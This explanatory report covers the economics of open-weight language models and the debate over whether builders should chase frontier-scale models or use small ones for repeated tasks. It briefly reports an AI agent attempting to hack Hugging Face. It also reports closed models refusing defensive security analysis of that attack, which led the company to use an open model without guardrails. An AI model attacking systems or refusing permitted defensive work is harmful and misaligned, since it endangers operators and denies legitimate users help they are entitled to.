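# Small and Large Open AI Models: Why Builders Chase the Frontier, and When Small Models Save Money on Repeated Tasks

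## What open-weight models are and what it costs to run them

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone may download and run, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral publish open-weight language models. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, run on computers their owners control, and customers can use them only through the owner's products or a paid interface.

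The best-known open-weight models are very large. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). The French company Mistral followed in October 2026 with a 1-trillion-parameter model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). But much of the work businesses give language models is simple and repetitive, and some researchers argue that open models less than a hundredth of that size could do it for far less money.

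### Parameters, tokens and the meaning of "open"

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are usually called "weights". When a model receives a text, it uses these numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one). It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Providers also bill by the token. They charge one price per million input tokens, which include the prompt and any documents sent with it, and usually a higher price per million output tokens. Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers bill these reasoning tokens as output, even when they hide them from the customer.

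Prices vary widely between models. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-led study of how to choose between models, gives list prices per million tokens of $1.75 for input and $14 for output for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3-chat, and $0.05 and $0.15 for Qwen-3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, had grown to roughly 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens by late 2025. At those list prices, a request of that size costs about 1.6 cents on GPT-5.3-chat and less than a twentieth of a cent on Qwen-3.5-9B. Input accounts for about two thirds of the GPT-5.3-chat cost, even though each output token is priced much higher.

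An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, requires developers of an open-source AI system to release the weights, their code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the data itself, a gap that BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) pointed out the day the definition was released.

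Even so, few developers meet it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the required data recipe. Journalists and companies say "open source" anyway, as in Yicai Global's headline *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The weights are enough for someone who only wants to run a model or train it a little further on their own examples, but the missing recipe matters to anyone who wants to build a comparable model from scratch.

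### Three ways to use a model

The simplest way to use a model is to pay its owner by the token. The customer sends text to the owner's API and gets text back, while the owner looks after the hardware. This is nearly the only way to use a closed model.

A customer can also pay a third-party host to run an open-weight model. The payment works the same way, but any company with suitable chips may sell access to the same weights, so hosts compete on price and speed. In *Inference economics of language models*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) estimated that hosts of two of Meta's Llama 3 models charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips alone.

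The remaining choice is to run the weights on hardware one buys or rents. This avoids a charge per token and lets the data stay on site, but the chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Public statistics also capture little of this use. Aubakirova and colleagues warn that people host small models themselves more than any other kind, so OpenRouter's figures miss a meaningful part of small-model use.

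### Why size costs money

A chip has to hold a model's weights in memory before it can compute with them. At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes. The small open model OLMo-2-1B has 1.48 billion parameters, so its weights take about 3 gigabytes (*LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, 2026) and fit easily on a gaming graphics card. Kimi K3 uses a 4-bit format, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take about 1.4 terabytes. NVIDIA's H100, a standard data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take eighteen of them to hold the weights alone.

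Next comes the work for each token. The chip performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and it must also read the weights out of memory. Erdil combines the two, for the simplest case of one chip and short texts, in a formula for the chip time that each token takes up:

$$\text{chip seconds per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{bB},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ the bytes per parameter, $B$ the bytes the chip can read per second, $C$ the operations it can perform per second, and $b$ the number of requests it handles together. Both terms grow in proportion to $N$, which is the basic reason large models cost more. But the reading term shrinks as $b$ rises, because one pass through the weights can serve every request in the batch. Past a certain batch size, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding requests no longer makes each token cheaper.

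The effect of sharing is large enough to swamp the effect of size. An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes, so it reads an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits in about 5. At the rent Erdil assumes, $2 an hour, a chip that serves one request at a time then costs about $2.70 per million tokens. Let a hundred requests share each pass and the same reading costs under 3 cents. (Real services also have to store and read a record of each conversation, and they have quiet hours, so they do worse than this.)

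Erdil cites 2024 prices from the host Fireworks, which charged 20 cents per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 90 cents for the 70-billion-parameter version. Running the small model for a single user, one request at a time, would have cost about three times as much per token as buying access to the large model on a busy shared server.

### Large to store, cheaper to run

The arithmetic so far assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Kimi K3 and many other large models use a mixture of experts instead. In each layer, many parallel blocks of weights ("experts") replace one big block, and a small trained router picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all the parameters it contains, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token.

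*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives Mistral's older Mixtral model as an example. It has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active, so it needs the memory of a 47-billion-parameter model but the computation of a 13-billion one. Kimi K3 activates a much smaller share of its parameters. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts, and only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. It has forty times the parameters of a dense 70-billion-parameter model but needs only about one and a half times the arithmetic per token. Model builders have a reason to keep adding experts, since each one adds almost nothing to computation, though *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that each one increases the memory required.

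The saving on memory reads is less dependable because it shrinks as more requests are batched together. Different tokens use different experts, and the hardware has to read every expert that any token in the batch uses. If routing were random and even, then by Erdil's formula Kimi K3 would read about 2% of its expert weights for one request, more than 80% for a hundred and about 97% for two hundred. A busy host reads nearly all the weights on each pass but can split the cost among many customers, while a lone user reads few of them and still has to pay for about eighteen chips' worth of memory. Very large open models are therefore cheap to run mainly for those with a lot of traffic.

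### What counts as small

There is no agreed size limit for a "small" model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from a group at NVIDIA, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough there to be practical for one user. In 2025 that covered most models below 10 billion parameters. The group chose not to define "small" by a fixed number of parameters because better hardware would soon make the number obsolete.

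Aubakirova and colleagues define small models as those with under 15 billion parameters, medium as 15 to 70 billion, and large as 70 billion or more. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) sorts models by price instead. Its "lightweight" group includes any model that costs less than $1 per million tokens, so a 70-billion-parameter Llama model falls in the same group as an 8-billion one.

Small, medium and large below refer to the OpenRouter bands, except where a cited work defines the sizes differently. Because the bands count total parameters, a model's band is a better guide to the memory it needs than to its price. Qwen3 235B, for example, counts as large although it uses only 22 billion parameters per token.

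### Repeated narrow tasks

A repeated narrow task is a job done many times in the same form, such as filing each message to a support desk under one of twenty headings, or copying the supplier, date and total from each invoice into the same three fields. Some models are built for one such task. IBM's Granite Docling V2, for example, converts documents. *Open source*, from the news digest AIAIAI.FYI, reports that the model's 500-million-parameter version processes 18.49 pages a second on one chip, or more than 66,000 pages an hour.

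In open-ended assistant work, the next request might be about a lease, a software bug or a child's homework, so nobody can list the possible requests or write an answer key in advance.

Agents blur the boundary between open and narrow tasks. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a job in steps, often by calling other software. In one *Switchcraft* example, a user asks an agent to put a company on a watchlist and buy its shares. The agent carries out this open request through a short series of calls in a strict format: look up the ticker symbol, add it to the list, fetch the price, place the order. The NVIDIA group argues for small models on the grounds that much of an agent's work consists of calls like these. A one-word mistake in such a simple call can still do harm, for example if the model writes "sell" when the user meant "buy".

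### Price per token and price per correct answer

A buyer with invoices to process wants correct records, and tokens are only a means to them. Erol and colleagues turn this into a measure they call cost-of-pass. If one attempt costs $C$ on average and succeeds with probability $R$, a correct answer costs

$$v = \frac{C}{R}$$

and the cost is infinite for a model that never succeeds. Cost per successful task is the same idea applied to a whole workload: the total running cost divided by the number of tasks done correctly. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight models on 9,746 software-calling requests, and their results allow the sum for each. The last column below divides cost by success rate.

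| Model | List price, input / output (per million tokens) | Correct | Cost per 1,000 requests | Cost per 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (closed) | $0.05 / $0.40 | 67.8% | $0.29 | $0.43 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B (open, small) | $0.05 / $0.15 | 64.9% | $0.35 | $0.54 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (open, large) | $0.60 / $3.00 | 36.4% | $1.61 | $4.42 |
| GPT-5.3-chat (closed) | $1.75 / $14.00 | 75.6% | $6.62 | $8.75 |
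| GPT-5.4 (closed) | $2.50 / $15.00 | 74.6% | $11.33 | $15.18 |

The Qwen model has the lowest list price of the eight, but it costs 23% more per request than GPT-5-nano because it uses more tokens. The accuracy ranking applies only to this mix of requests. Kimi-K2.5 came last here but fifth on a held-out benchmark.

Reversals like Qwen's are common. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a combined list price of $3.50, against $15.75 for GPT-5.2, but cost more to run, $643 to $527. On one competition mathematics problem that both models solved, Gemini used more than 11,000 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 used a few hundred. When any two of the models were compared on the same task, the one with the lower list price cost more 21.8% of the time. That share rose to 32% in the paper's revised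 version, which added work by agents. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found the same pattern in an experiment with a graduate economics exam. Claude Opus models, which have a high price per token, averaged about 700 tokens an answer, while a Grok model with a low price averaged more than 10,000.

Dividing cost by the success rate can also mislead. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports results for a small model, Qwen-4B, with reasoning on and off. Accuracy was 77.1% with reasoning and 53.0% without, but reasoning took 4.5 times the tokens. Each correct answer therefore took about 11,300 tokens with reasoning and 3,700 without, so turning reasoning off looks better by this measure even though nearly half the answers are wrong. The measure is useful when somebody can easily spot failures and try again. If mistakes such as wrong invoices would go out uncaught,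 the buyer needs to set a minimum accuracy before comparing costs.

Retries don't always help. For 14.3% of the requests in *Switchcraft*, none of the eight models succeeded. On one set of proof-writing tasks in *TLA-Verus* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b used 26,600 reasoning tokens per attempt and solved nothing, so its cost per success was infinite at any price per token.

### The three positions

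Builders of the largest open models, such as Moonshot, want anyone to be able to study, run and build on the most capable AI. The NVIDIA group argues that small models are already good enough for most of the calls an agent makes, suit those calls better and cost less. People who favor using one large general model for everything respond that it understands language better even on narrow tasks, and that a provider can offset much of the small model's price advantage by spreading millions of requests over its chips.

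## Why open-model builders aim for the largest models

Nathan Lambert, who later complained that builders were obsessed with very large open models, made some of the best arguments for them in July 2025. He was then at the Allen Institute for AI, and he published *The American DeepSeek Project* in his newsletter, Interconnects. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open model that performed close to the best closed ones. Lambert wanted an American model at DeepSeek's scale within two years, published with its training data, code and logs as well as its weights. He estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million.

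### The case for scale

Lambert worried that AI would give a few companies extreme power. He thought people could not really choose to do without AI, just as they cannot with electricity, and that pausing its development was impractical, so the remaining option was to make the open alternatives good. They had to be large because, in his view, open models needed to become much stronger before anyone could build a rival to products such as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

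In the summer of 2026, an attempted break-in gave Hugging Face, the leading distributor of open models, a reason to want such an alternative. The company reported that an AI agent had tried to hack its systems, an incident Lambert and Brand discussed in *Open models recap*, a podcast from that July. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude, but their safety guardrails blocked the work, so it turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, said GLM was less capable but had no guardrails against this kind of defensive work. A small model trained for one routine job would have been little help, since nobody can prepare one for an attack that hasn't happened yet.

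In August 2025 Lambert turned his proposal into a campaign, the ATOM Project (for American Truly Open Models), and put more emphasis on national standing. The founding text, Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, counted at least five Chinese labs whose open models matched or beat the best American one. Developers' variants of Alibaba's Qwen made up more than 40% of the new language models on Hugging Face each month, while the share built on Meta's Llama had fallen from nearly 50% to 15%. Lambert wanted at least one American lab, and preferably several, to have 10,000 or more leading-edge chips for training open models. He advised against spreading the money over many small projects, because none would have enough computing power to build a leading model.

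A similar argument applies in other countries. Lambert (2026) predicted in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every wealthy nation would come to see AI as a matter of national security, and that open models would probably be the only way to start a domestic effort. According to Lambert and Brand, President Xi Jinping committed China to openness as a strategy in a July 2026 speech.

The campaign also appealed to the needs of researchers, who need a model's weights, and preferably its training data, to study how it works or change how it learns. Lambert told Turing Post that open models would drive the next ten years of AI research. This is a good reason to release models openly, but a weaker reason to make them large. Researchers adopted Meta's original LLaMA models, which ranged from 7 to 65 billion parameters, partly because some of them fitted on popular chips, as the ATOM text itself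 notes. In July 2026 Lambert said that much language-model research was still designed around small Qwen models. Releasing weights without the training data also falls short of what he had asked for.

Size matters more for adaptability. A company can train a broadly capable model further for its own work, and a large model gives it more to start from. Moonshot AI did this with its own Kimi K3. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the company gave K3 much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, across hundreds of domains, and that it improved in every one. Lambert guessed that outside companies could train K3 to match the best closed models in many niches. Anyone may adapt K3, but few can afford to because, as Brand pointed out, just loading the weights takes a whole server of NVIDIA's B300 chips.

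In the ATOM text, Lambert asked for a family of models in different sizes, including some small enough to run on a phone, and said that only the hardest tasks need the largest ones.

### What a company gains by giving a model away

The public has these reasons to want large open models, but a company that pays to train one needs its own. By March 2026, Lambert thought very few companies had a direct financial reason, though they could gain influence quickly. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he wrote that one good release can win a company substantial use and attention without corporate contracts or a marketing campaign.

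That works only if people notice the release. Lambert calls the adoption of open models "brutally concentrated": many companies publish models with impressive scores, and only the most successful get any real use. A builder that comes fifth at the frontier may therefore get almost nothing for its money, which gives it a strong reason to make the next model bigger. Smaller releases have struggled for attention. The ATOM Project (2025) noted that about as many American labs as Chinese ones were releasing high-quality models, but that many of the American models were smaller and had stricter licences, and so had "a far more muted impact". (The comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of the licences.)

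Investors also push builders toward the frontier. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Chinese labs pay slightly more attention to benchmark scores than American closed labs do because they need to maintain the story that they are keeping up, which Lambert considers "crucial to fundraising and adoption". He said in July that investors also expect many American builders to release a model they can call "frontier", and that this leads them to attempt something very hard when they could compete on size or ease of adaptation.

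It also costs less to follow the leading labs than to be one. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the top American labs pay enormous sums for new training data and practice environments, and that labs a few months behind buy the same material later at a steep discount. A Moonshot engineer told him that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier.

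Chip and cloud companies have a different motive because they sell the computing that open models run on. NVIDIA supports open models so that more customers will buy its chips. Amazon built its first open-weight model, Ergo, alongside a new chip of its own. Amazon said customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*).

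### From R1 to three trillion parameters

DeepSeek's R1 showed how much attention an open release could bring. Several Chinese companies began building their own general models only after seeing it, and many roughly matched the best open models within just six months, according to Lambert (quoted in Willison, 2025). Few people did much with R1 itself. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) even say that no one used it for economically valuable work. They think Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, by contrast, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion.

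The models grew quickly over that time. In August 2025, the ATOM text put the size needed to reach the frontier at 200 to 600 billion parameters or more. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Three days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion, and promised to release its weights. Lambert expected Qwen 3.8 to have less impact because Alibaba's biggest models had not been as strong for their size as its small ones.

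Since then, builders have improved models at this scale rather than making them much bigger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on October 23, is K3 with more training. Moonshot sold access to it for about two weeks before putting the weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Amazon released Ergo on December 1. It has 1.1 trillion parameters (Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026), and Lambert and Brand judged it the best American open-weight model in a while (*Podcast #21*, 2026). NVIDIA has announced its next open-weight model, Nemotron 4 Super, for early 2027.

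### Measuring the distance to the closed leaders

With every large open release, people ask how far the model is behind the frontier. The most popular measure is the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from about ten benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the day it was announced, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Willison called it the first time an open-weight model, or one about to be, had scored so well against the frontier.

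Less than a week later, on October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of the index, on which Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and K3.1 Pro 46. The gap between the best open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12, although the models themselves had not changed. Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, so the best model anyone could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5.

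The new index has two new tests, one in coding and one in science, and harder versions of three others. It also relies more on tests with private questions or answers, which now make up 60% of it. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already given such tests more weight in September "to prevent gaming". It is hard to tell how much of K3.1 Pro's fall came from the private tests and how much from the subjects tested. Lambert thinks both played a part. In his view, the best open labs do train towards known benchmarks "a little", and the old index made them look better than they were, but the new one also favours the areas that closed labs are moving into. He would rather keep the tests public so that outsiders can find mistakes in them.

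Another measure of the gap is the number of days since a closed model first reached the open model's score. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Lambert and Brand said Chinese models had usually been four to six months behind and American ones eight or nine, so Ergo's gap of about six months was a good result for an American model.

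How far open models trail closed ones also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Epoch has a separate version for cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored on the cybersecurity version where the leading closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

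Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. That time halved from one era to the next. But closed labs keep improving in the meantime, so open builders can copy each breakthrough faster without getting closer to the current leader.

A gap of a few months can matter much more for some jobs than for others. When it released Ergo, Amazon (2026) published scores for eight open-weight and five closed models on twelve tests. The table below shows six of those tests. Its last column gives the better of the scores from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, two closed models from the previous generation.

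| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Best previous-generation closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 75.2 (Fable 5.2) | 69.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 73.3 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 76.4 (Fable 5.2) | 47.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 63.3 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 65.2 (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) | 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 70.2 (Fable 5.2) | 9.0 |
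| ProgramBench (long, exploratory coding) | 24.1 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 68.8 (Opus 5.5) | 21.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 (Ergo) | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) | 7.3 |

The best open-weight model beat both of the older closed models on all twelve of Amazon's tests, so by that measure open models are less than a generation behind. But closed models improved far more on some tests than on others in that generation. A buyer who chose the best open model would lose nothing on DeepSWE, three points on AutomationBench-AA and 52 points on the very long tasks. The gap seems to depend mainly on how long and open-ended the work is. Brand suspects that K3.1 Pro's training taught it to pursue a stated goal well, but not to explore when it first has to work out what the goal requires.

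Amazon ran most of these tests itself while promoting its own model, so small differences mean little. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro scored 63.3% in Amazon's run, 65.7% in Moonshot's and 67% in Artificial Analysis's. These scores vary too much to show whether K3.1 Pro is better or worse than Opus 5.5.

Benchmarks can also miss unreliability. Brand paid to use Kimi K3 for his own programming. He found its code simpler and more readable than that of OpenAI's Codex, but when he had Codex check it, Codex found unusual cases that K3 had missed. Lambert thinks closed models are generally more robust than open ones with similar scores, and that this matters most when one user keeps bringing new problems. The difference should matter less for a company that runs the same kind of invoice through the same prompt all day, since it can test the model on its own invoices first.

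### Is the chase an obsession?

In March 2026, Lambert wrote that there was "too much obsession" with having the best open-model companies compete at the frontier, and that some builders were "slightly deluded" about how competitive they were. Businesses that wanted cheap, reliable models for repetitive jobs had few good options. He thought the excitement over open models catching up distracted people from this demand.

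His evidence for the demand is limited. Several companies building agents had asked him for such models, but their requests don't show how large the market is. From similar conversations, he also concluded that the best closed models were still better at most of these tasks.

There is better evidence that people will pay for large open models. Moonshot and Z.ai both sell coding plans, and Lambert reports very high demand for them even though the models are free to download. Brand bought Moonshot's top plan for $200 soon after K3 came out. So many people had signed up that the servers were overloaded, and users constantly complained of errors. Through its API, Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Opus 5.5. At that price, an average OpenRouter request costs about as much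 as it would on GPT-5.3-chat, a closed model.

K3's size probably helps Moonshot charge for access to it, even though Moonshot is giving the model away. Few customers have the hardware to run K3 themselves, so most have to rent access. Moonshot is the only seller until it releases the weights, and then it has to compete with other hosts. Hosting is already a big business. Fireworks, one of those hosts, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues say is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. A builder of small models would find it harder to charge for access, because customers could run them on hardware they already own.

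Strong demand does not guarantee a profit. Lambert says hosts of open models currently earn wide margins because chips are scarce, and those margins may not last. In April he predicted that Chinese open-model labs would have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of the year. Moonshot has since released K3 and K3.1 Pro, so it could still pay for training, whatever its finances. Lambert's forecast of a widening gap has also had mixed results. In July he said the gap seemed to be shrinking, but in October the new index made it look wider again.

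Chasing the frontier looks like a reasonable bet for a company like Moonshot, which has users, paying customers and a model that people compare with the best closed ones. The bet is much worse for a lab that starts further behind. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom Lambert quotes, observes that Google DeepMind, Meta and the developer of Grok have regularly fallen behind the Chinese labs while spending more. Even if each new lab has sensible reasons to try, the industry can end up with too many large models that hardly anyone uses. Lambert's criticism is fair to that extent, though "obsession" poorly describes companies responding to what investors and users reward.

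Lambert has not given up on large open models. In April 2026, a month after his complaint, he proposed in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* that companies pay for them jointly. He argued that training a competitive model was coming to cost billions of dollars, and that fewer and fewer companies would spend that much on something they gave away. Many more might pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost in return for early access or a say in the sizes of the models. He admitted that his instinct was that such a scheme would fail, because training a model takes a single focused team and a consortium has to please all its members. He still thought the need for open models would eventually force companies to try.

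NVIDIA was already paying for something similar on its own, through the Nemotron Coalition. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and Lambert expected much of the company's funding for open models to end. He wrote that the only lasting solution was to build up a "truly frontier" open lab in the United States, and named the heads of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as the most likely allies. Amazon released Ergo seventeen days later, which surprised both him and Brand.

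## The argument for small open models on repeated tasks

In June 2025, Peter Belcak and seven colleagues at NVIDIA Research argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that most of an agent's work does not need a frontier model. People who favour small models still rely on the paper's figures. *Exstill*, a paper on a new chip design, repeated them in November 2026.

### The NVIDIA group's case

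The group argues that a small model can be capable enough for an agent because developers already use long prompts to confine a general-purpose large model to a handful of operations, and the small model only has to match it on those. The group cites published results for models such as Microsoft's Phi-2 and Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models at commonsense reasoning and code generation while running about 15 times faster. xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools. These results show that a small model can match a particular larger one on a particular benchmark, but not that it can match the model a buyer would otherwise use today.

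The group thinks small models suit agents better, mainly because they format output more reliably. An agent passes a model's output straight to other software, which fails if the layout is wrong. A general model knows many layouts and occasionally picks the wrong one, which is less likely with a small model trained on a single layout. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter open model on a company's past warranty claims to recommend a repair, given the customer's complaint and the cause. Before this training, the model followed the required format on none of 200 test claims, or on 6.5% of them when the prompt spelled out the format. After training, it followed the format on all of them.

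But a different 7-billion-parameter model reached 86.5% with only a prompt, and the comparison included no frontier model. Developers can also enforce a format on a model of any size by blocking every token that would violate it, so formatting alone is a weak reason to prefer a small model.

The group's best-known figure is that serving a model of 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much response time, energy and arithmetic as serving a 7-billion-parameter model. The ratio does not refer to prices. The group did not measure it but cited four sources, which vary in quality. Microsoft's *Explore AI models* (2024), a guide for business customers, lists small models as cheaper but gives no ratio. Invisible's *Small language models vs. large language models* is marketing from a company that offers to deploy small models for its customers.

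The range is still plausible for dense models, though not for mixtures of experts, because it roughly matches the differences in size. Models with 70 billion and 175 billion parameters are 10 and 25 times as large as one with 7 billion. Measured costs have also fallen in or near this range. The University of Michigan's *ChatGPT stand-ins* found that small models cut the cost of one customer-facing tool by a factor of 5 to 29. In the *Switchcraft* tests, Qwen-3.5-9B cost about a nineteenth as much per request as GPT-5.3-chat. These savings don't come from openness itself, since the closed GPT-5-nano cost even less than Qwen in the same tests.

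The group also estimates that small models could take over 40 to 70% of the large-model calls in three open-source agent frameworks. This figure is the authors' judgement. They listed what each framework uses a language model for, decided which of those uses were routine, and settled on a percentage:

| Framework | What it does | Work for small models | Work for large models | Replaceable calls |
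|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with a model in each role | Routine code, documents that follow a template | System design, adaptive planning, debugging | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates office workflows | Simple commands, templated messages | Multi-step reasoning, long conversations | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates a computer through screenshots and simulated input | Repetitive sequences of clicks | Changing screens, unexpected errors | 70% |

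They did not report counting the calls or trying a small model on any of them.

NVIDIA, which sells the hardware that all these models run on, notes on the paper's web page that the views are the authors' own. The company could still benefit from an argument for using less computing per task, because businesses that run their own small models need chips too, and cheaper AI may lead people to use more of it. Two of the seven model families cited in the paper as evidence of capability are NVIDIA's own.

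### One small model, many adapters

Lambert's proposal, published in Interconnects in March 2026, is more specific. He imagines one small open model with a series of LoRA adapters that specialise it for a company's routine jobs. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights that changes how a model behaves without altering its original weights. For example, an adapter for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights might consist of two strips of 4,096 by 16, which together contain less than 1% as many numbers as the block.

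A company could therefore keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply a different adapter for each job. With suitable software, it could also process requests for different jobs in the same batch. That would help keep the chip busy when no single job has enough requests.

A closed frontier model would direct the work and call the small model as a tool. Lambert thinks any task a frontier agent does tens or hundreds of times is a candidate for a small model. The small model could also read private files on the user's own machine and pass only a summary to the closed model. For such work, he wrote, small open models can be "10X faster and 100X cheaper".

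He gives no calculation for either number. At list prices, an average OpenRouter request costs about 90 times as much on Opus 5.5 as on Qwen-3.5-9B, which is close to his second number. The actual ratio is probably lower, because cheap models often use more tokens.

A company that keeps a frontier model in charge also has to go on paying for it. Suppose the work that moves to the small model accounts for a share $s$ of the original bill, and the small model does it for $1/k$ of the cost. The new bill, as a fraction of the old one, is

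$$1 - s + \frac{s}{k}$$

If a company moves work that makes up 60% of its bill to a small model, the bill falls to 46% of the original when the small model is 10 times cheaper, and to 41% when it is 100 times cheaper. Past a certain point, the company saves much more by moving more work than by finding an even cheaper model.

*Delegent* (2026) describes an experiment close to Lambert's proposal, but without extra training. GPT-6.1 Sol handed the easy parts of programming tasks to an open 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The number of completed tasks stayed the same, and the total cost fell to 38% of the original. This 2.6-fold saving is large but well short of 100-fold.

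The NVIDIA group's 40 to 70% is a share of calls, and the formula also shows why it can't be read as a saving, since some calls cost far more than others. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) examined a working home-automation agent that makes five kinds of call. (NVIDIA supplied their computers.) One kind, which turns a request into commands for lights and other devices, accounted for 81% of the spending on the closed model. Its prompt has to list every device in the building, so it runs to about 28,000 tokens. It was not the hardest kind of call, which helps the case for small models.

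Lambert wants builders to release models that are excellent at one to three dull tasks, and to judge them by how much computing and time they save. Most builders advertise their small models with scores on general benchmarks, which the NVIDIA group had also criticised. A competition mathematics score, for example, is of little use to a company that needs a model to sort support tickets.

Lambert concedes that closed models are still better at most of these tasks, so his proposal is partly a request for models that nobody has built yet. *AgenticQwen* (2026), which introduces a family of small models for agents, similarly complains that Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek rarely release small models that are good at this kind of work.

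The supply of good small open models may be improving. In March, Lambert thought Google's small Gemma models were a major step down from Qwen. By the middle of the year, he called Gemma 4 "a wild success" in Interconnects. He also predicted that open models would gain share in repetitive automation, and that this would attract investment in efficient, specialised models.

### When is a model good enough?

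Lambert and the NVIDIA group both assume that, for routine work, ability beyond a certain level is wasted. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the computer scientist Colin Raffel (2026) asks where that level lies, borrowing a comparison from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. In the 1960s, after years of planes getting faster, Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner, and the 747 came second. Sixty years later, airliners still look like the 747, because crossing the Atlantic in half the time was not worth the extra cost and inconvenience. Raffel wonders if language models will go the same way as the cost of training them rises about fivefold each year.

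Raffel gives the example of the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small bug in an app's interface. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better. He asks "how big is big enough?" and suspects the answer is a lot smaller than today's frontier models. He would rather see researchers shrink models that are already good enough than keep scaling up.

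This argument works best for repeated narrow tasks, because once a model copies every invoice correctly, a more capable one can't improve the results. The comparison with aviation is less convincing for open-ended work, because a faster plane only reaches the same airport sooner, while a better model can do jobs that the old one could not do at all, as the latest closed models' gains on Amazon's very long tasks suggest.

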